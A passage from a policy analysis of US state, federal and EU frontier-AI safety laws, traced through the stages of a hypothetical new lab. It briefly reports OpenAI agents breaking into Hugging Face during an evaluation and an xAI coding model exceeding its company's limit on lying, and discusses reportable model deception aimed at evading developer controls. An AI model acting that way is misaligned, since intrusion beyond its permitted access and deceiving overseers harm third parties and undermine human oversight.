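| "Large" status, January 2030 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on the risks of internal use | Same, and file a disclosure statement | As in New York, and hire an independent auditor every year | No change |

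California's law took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois does not require frameworks or audits until 2028.

### What the training run triggers

A lab with two billion dollars in the bank comes under these laws only when it starts the large training run. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, leaves out the words about intention, so in Illinois the lab could argue that its duties begin only when the run passes 10^26, a month after it starts.

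In all three states, the attorney general can seek civil penalties for a hidden incident or a false statement only from a *large* frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If the example lab concealed an incident in 2028, it would break the law but face no fine under the statute.

The duty to report is also narrow. If someone steals the weights, or the lab loses control of the model, the lab has to tell the state only if a person is hurt or killed. Deception by the model can be reportable without an injury, but only if the deception was meant to get around the developer's controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so under these definitions OpenAI would have had to report it only if it qualified as deception.

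The whistleblower rules have more force against a young lab. In California, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for punishing her for reporting a danger. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A lab of 50 people might have two such employees, or none if the founders hired no safety staff. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules and also amended its general whistleblower law to forbid any employer from punishing any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the new Act.

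Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, though the state's general labour law gives employees some protection. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, as California's SB 53 already does in nearly the same words, though the law firm presents the channel as an Illinois addition. In both states, only large developers have to provide it.

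The EU requires more at this point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before a large run, so the example lab would have to give notice by about October 2027. It could argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission would decide.

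Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must then finish a safety framework within four weeks. The three states would not require one from the same lab until more than two years later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a developer with no revenue can be fined up to €15 million. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also covered reports of violations of the Act.

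### A year of internal use

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The example lab could therefore use its model internally to write code and run experiments for all of 2028 without publishing anything. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This lab isn't large yet, so officials would hear about the model only if a serious incident occurred or an employee came forward.

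It is less clear whether European law applies. The Act's duties fall on providers, meaning developers that put a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that happens. But according to one of its recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Pistillo's paper on internal deployment presents arguments for and against applying the duties before a model is on the market. The lab in the example plans to sell in Europe, so ignoring the Act would be rash. A lab like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing for years, has a stronger argument that it is not a provider.

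### Release, and the wait for revenue

When the lab releases its model, the states require a short report listing a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. None of these items covers the model's dangers, so a developer could complete the report truthfully for a model that helps people make weapons.

The lab's revenue passes $500 million during 2029, and on 1 January 2030 it becomes large. By then the model has been on the market for almost a year, and more than two years have passed since the lab finished training it. Illinois allows another 90 days before the yearly audits have to begin. (The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a lab that a big company controls is large from its first big run. SpaceX's purchase put xAI in this position. A minority investment from Google would not have the same effect.)

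Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A state can now punish a company for breaking its own policy, which it could not do in 2023. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. If SB 53 had been in force in August 2025, when an xAI coding model exceeded the company's own limit on lying, California might have been able to seek a penalty, provided the model was large enough for the law to cover.

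But the company still writes the framework, and SB 53 gives it another reason to keep its promises vague. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer can also remove a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and xAI removed its numerical limits while the law was in force, and it did not forbid either change.

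The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its legal duties, which is easier than judging whether its model is safe. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the public gets a redacted report. The company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and will publish a list of those that have filed. These lists are a modest version of the register Toner and Fist wanted in 2023. They will omit labs that have not filed, which are the ones officials know least about.

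### How New York came to use a revenue test

New York's original RAISE Act would have covered the example lab much earlier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost about $280 million, so the lab would have qualified in 2027 even with no revenue.

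Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment added California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

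Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". But a small lab training with 2 × 10^26 FLOP isn't necessarily behind the frontier. SB 53 offers a way to fix this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. A lab with $2 billion is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. The department could recommend adding a test based on money raised or spent, though the legislature would have to adopt it.

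### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue for regulating AI at the company level in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They consider a compute threshold for individual models a poor trigger for regulation, partly because newer systems gain so much of their ability after the main training run. A law could instead cover companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. Financial regulators already work this way, supervising a bank as a whole as well as its products.

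This approach suits several dangers that model-based rules handle badly. Weak security, secret internal use and managers who ignore warnings are faults of a company, and they affect every model it has. A spending threshold would also leave most start-ups alone, and officials would not have to judge their models.

A spending threshold misses a lab that builds something dangerous cheaply. Founders could also split a company in two to stay under the threshold, though a law can count affiliates together, as the state laws do. The threshold could cover companies the rules aren't meant for, such as a retailer that spends $1 billion on AI to recommend products. Requiring a large model as well would exclude the retailer but still miss the low-spending lab.

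The state laws combine both approaches by applying their main duties only to developers with both a large model and large revenue. A new lab with a large model but little revenue is therefore exempt from those duties. Whether a company-based rule reaches a new lab depends on what it measures, and spending is a better sign than revenue of what a lab can build.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

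Two federal proposals use a lab's spending in opposite ways to decide whether it is covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, makes spending a further condition for coverage. Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework the company published in June, under which heavy spending is enough even without revenue, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

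| Rule | When a developer of a very large model counts as large | The example lab |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | January 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue above $50 million *and* at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over 36 months | About March 2029 |
| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million a year *or* more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Late 2029, or earlier if it spends faster |

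The FRONTIER Act would cover the example lab soonest because its revenue threshold is low and officials would apply it every month. But a lab that sells nothing would stay below the $50 million threshold however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence, with about $8 billion and no product, would come under Anthropic's rules once it trained a big enough model and spent more than $1 billion in a year. It would never count as large under the other two. The example lab could also stay below Anthropic's spending threshold by spending $600 million a year until its money ran out.

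Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish a framework, register with a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A stricter tier, for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months, would require continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO). The government would license the IVOs but not the labs. An IVO would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is close to the safety case that Marcus asked for in 2023. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored it.

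The emergency power matters more for a new lab. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

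This power covers every frontier developer, including one with no revenue, from the start of its large run. None of the three state laws grants a similar power. A 45-day halt to all work would cost the example lab about $74 million in running expenses, so it would have good reason to contest a weak case. Anthropic's draft would make the government ask a judge first. That protects a lab better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could be slow in an emergency.

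The bill also defines an incident more broadly. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, a rule that would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Oddly, officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not reduce the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

### Would federal law replace the state laws?

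Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. General laws, rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children would remain in force.

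Supporters want one national standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, spoke of avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. So far there are three state laws, and their definitions are nearly identical. All three let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal rules, once those exist, though Illinois will accept only a federal scheme that includes independent audits. The burden on developers could grow if many more states pass their own laws.

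The effect of preemption on safety depends on the lab. For the example lab in 2028, it would replace state duties that carry no fines with federal duties that carry penalties of up to $1 million a day and a possible emergency order. That looks stricter, but the summary mentions no federal whistleblower protection, and it is unclear whether California's and Illinois's protections would survive. States, which have so far acted first in this field, would also lose the chance to correct a weak federal law.

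Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors of the bill, from both parties, in November. By then Trahan was rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This could involve officials during the year of internal use, which the state laws barely cover, but only if the duty applied regardless of revenue.

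Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party will control both chambers from January, so she may not need his support in the House. She would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the President's signature.

### Promises for the stages the law misses

A founder could start to fill these gaps by promising to follow SB 53's rules for large developers from the day the first large run starts. The wording already exists, lawyers have studied it, and the lab will have to comply anyway if it succeeds. But this promise would not cover the lab at founding, and it would not require notice before the run or outside testing. The promises below go further, drawing on elements METR found in company frameworks, such as thresholds, safeguards, conditions for stopping and clear responsibility.

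| Stage | What the lab would promise | Trigger | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | To publish a safety framework, and to let a majority of the independent directors stop any training run or release | The first outside investment | Anyone, from the framework and the company's charter |
| Before the large run | To give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 30 days' notice, and not to start until an outside firm confirms that the weights are secure to a stated level | Any run expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP | The compute provider and the security firm |
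| Before internal use | Not to let the model write code or run experiments for the lab until outside evaluators have tested it, and to stop if it passes a threshold without the matching safeguard | The end of training, or a major upgrade | The evaluators, if their contract lets them publish |
| Before release | To publish the test results, with a statement the evaluators wrote themselves, 14 days in advance | The first access for outsiders, including open weights | Anyone |

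The founding promise takes a few weeks of work, but the directors' veto could cost this lab $100 million if investors wanted the 5 per cent discount in the earlier example. Founders can also fairly object that they don't yet know what they will build, so a detailed framework would soon be wrong. A short framework that ties later duties to test results, like Magic's, avoids most of this problem. The veto belongs in the charter, with a rule that the founders can't remove it on their own.

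Giving notice before the large training run costs almost nothing. Security costs much more. If it delayed all the lab's work by a month, the lab would spend $50 million while it waited. A harder problem is that no new lab can keep out the best government hackers, and Anthropic doubts that any company can do so alone. A promise of "adequate" security would then be either false or a promise never to train. It would be more honest for the lab to name the attackers it can resist, such as criminal gangs, and say publicly that it can't yet stop a foreign intelligence service. Its directors would then have to decide whether the model is worth training despite that risk.

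The hardest promise to keep is to let outside evaluators test a new model before the lab uses it internally. A month of tests would cost at most another $50 million, and less if other work continued, but a rival could spend that month using its own new model to speed up research. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a promise to test first would not have prevented the break-in. The evaluators should therefore inspect the test environment before the model runs in it, and the first tests should be offline. The lab would still be paying the evaluators and could dismiss them, so its contract with them should let them warn the directors and the government directly.

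The public report is cheap by comparison. The lab's total spending over the fourteen-day wait is about $23 million, and most of its work would continue during that time. It would have exposed the missing system card for xAI's Grok 4 before anyone could use the model, instead of six weeks after. Publishing a bad result doesn't stop a release unless someone has the power to act on it, so the two-week wait is worth little without the directors' veto from the founding stage. The wait matters most for open weights, which nobody can recall.
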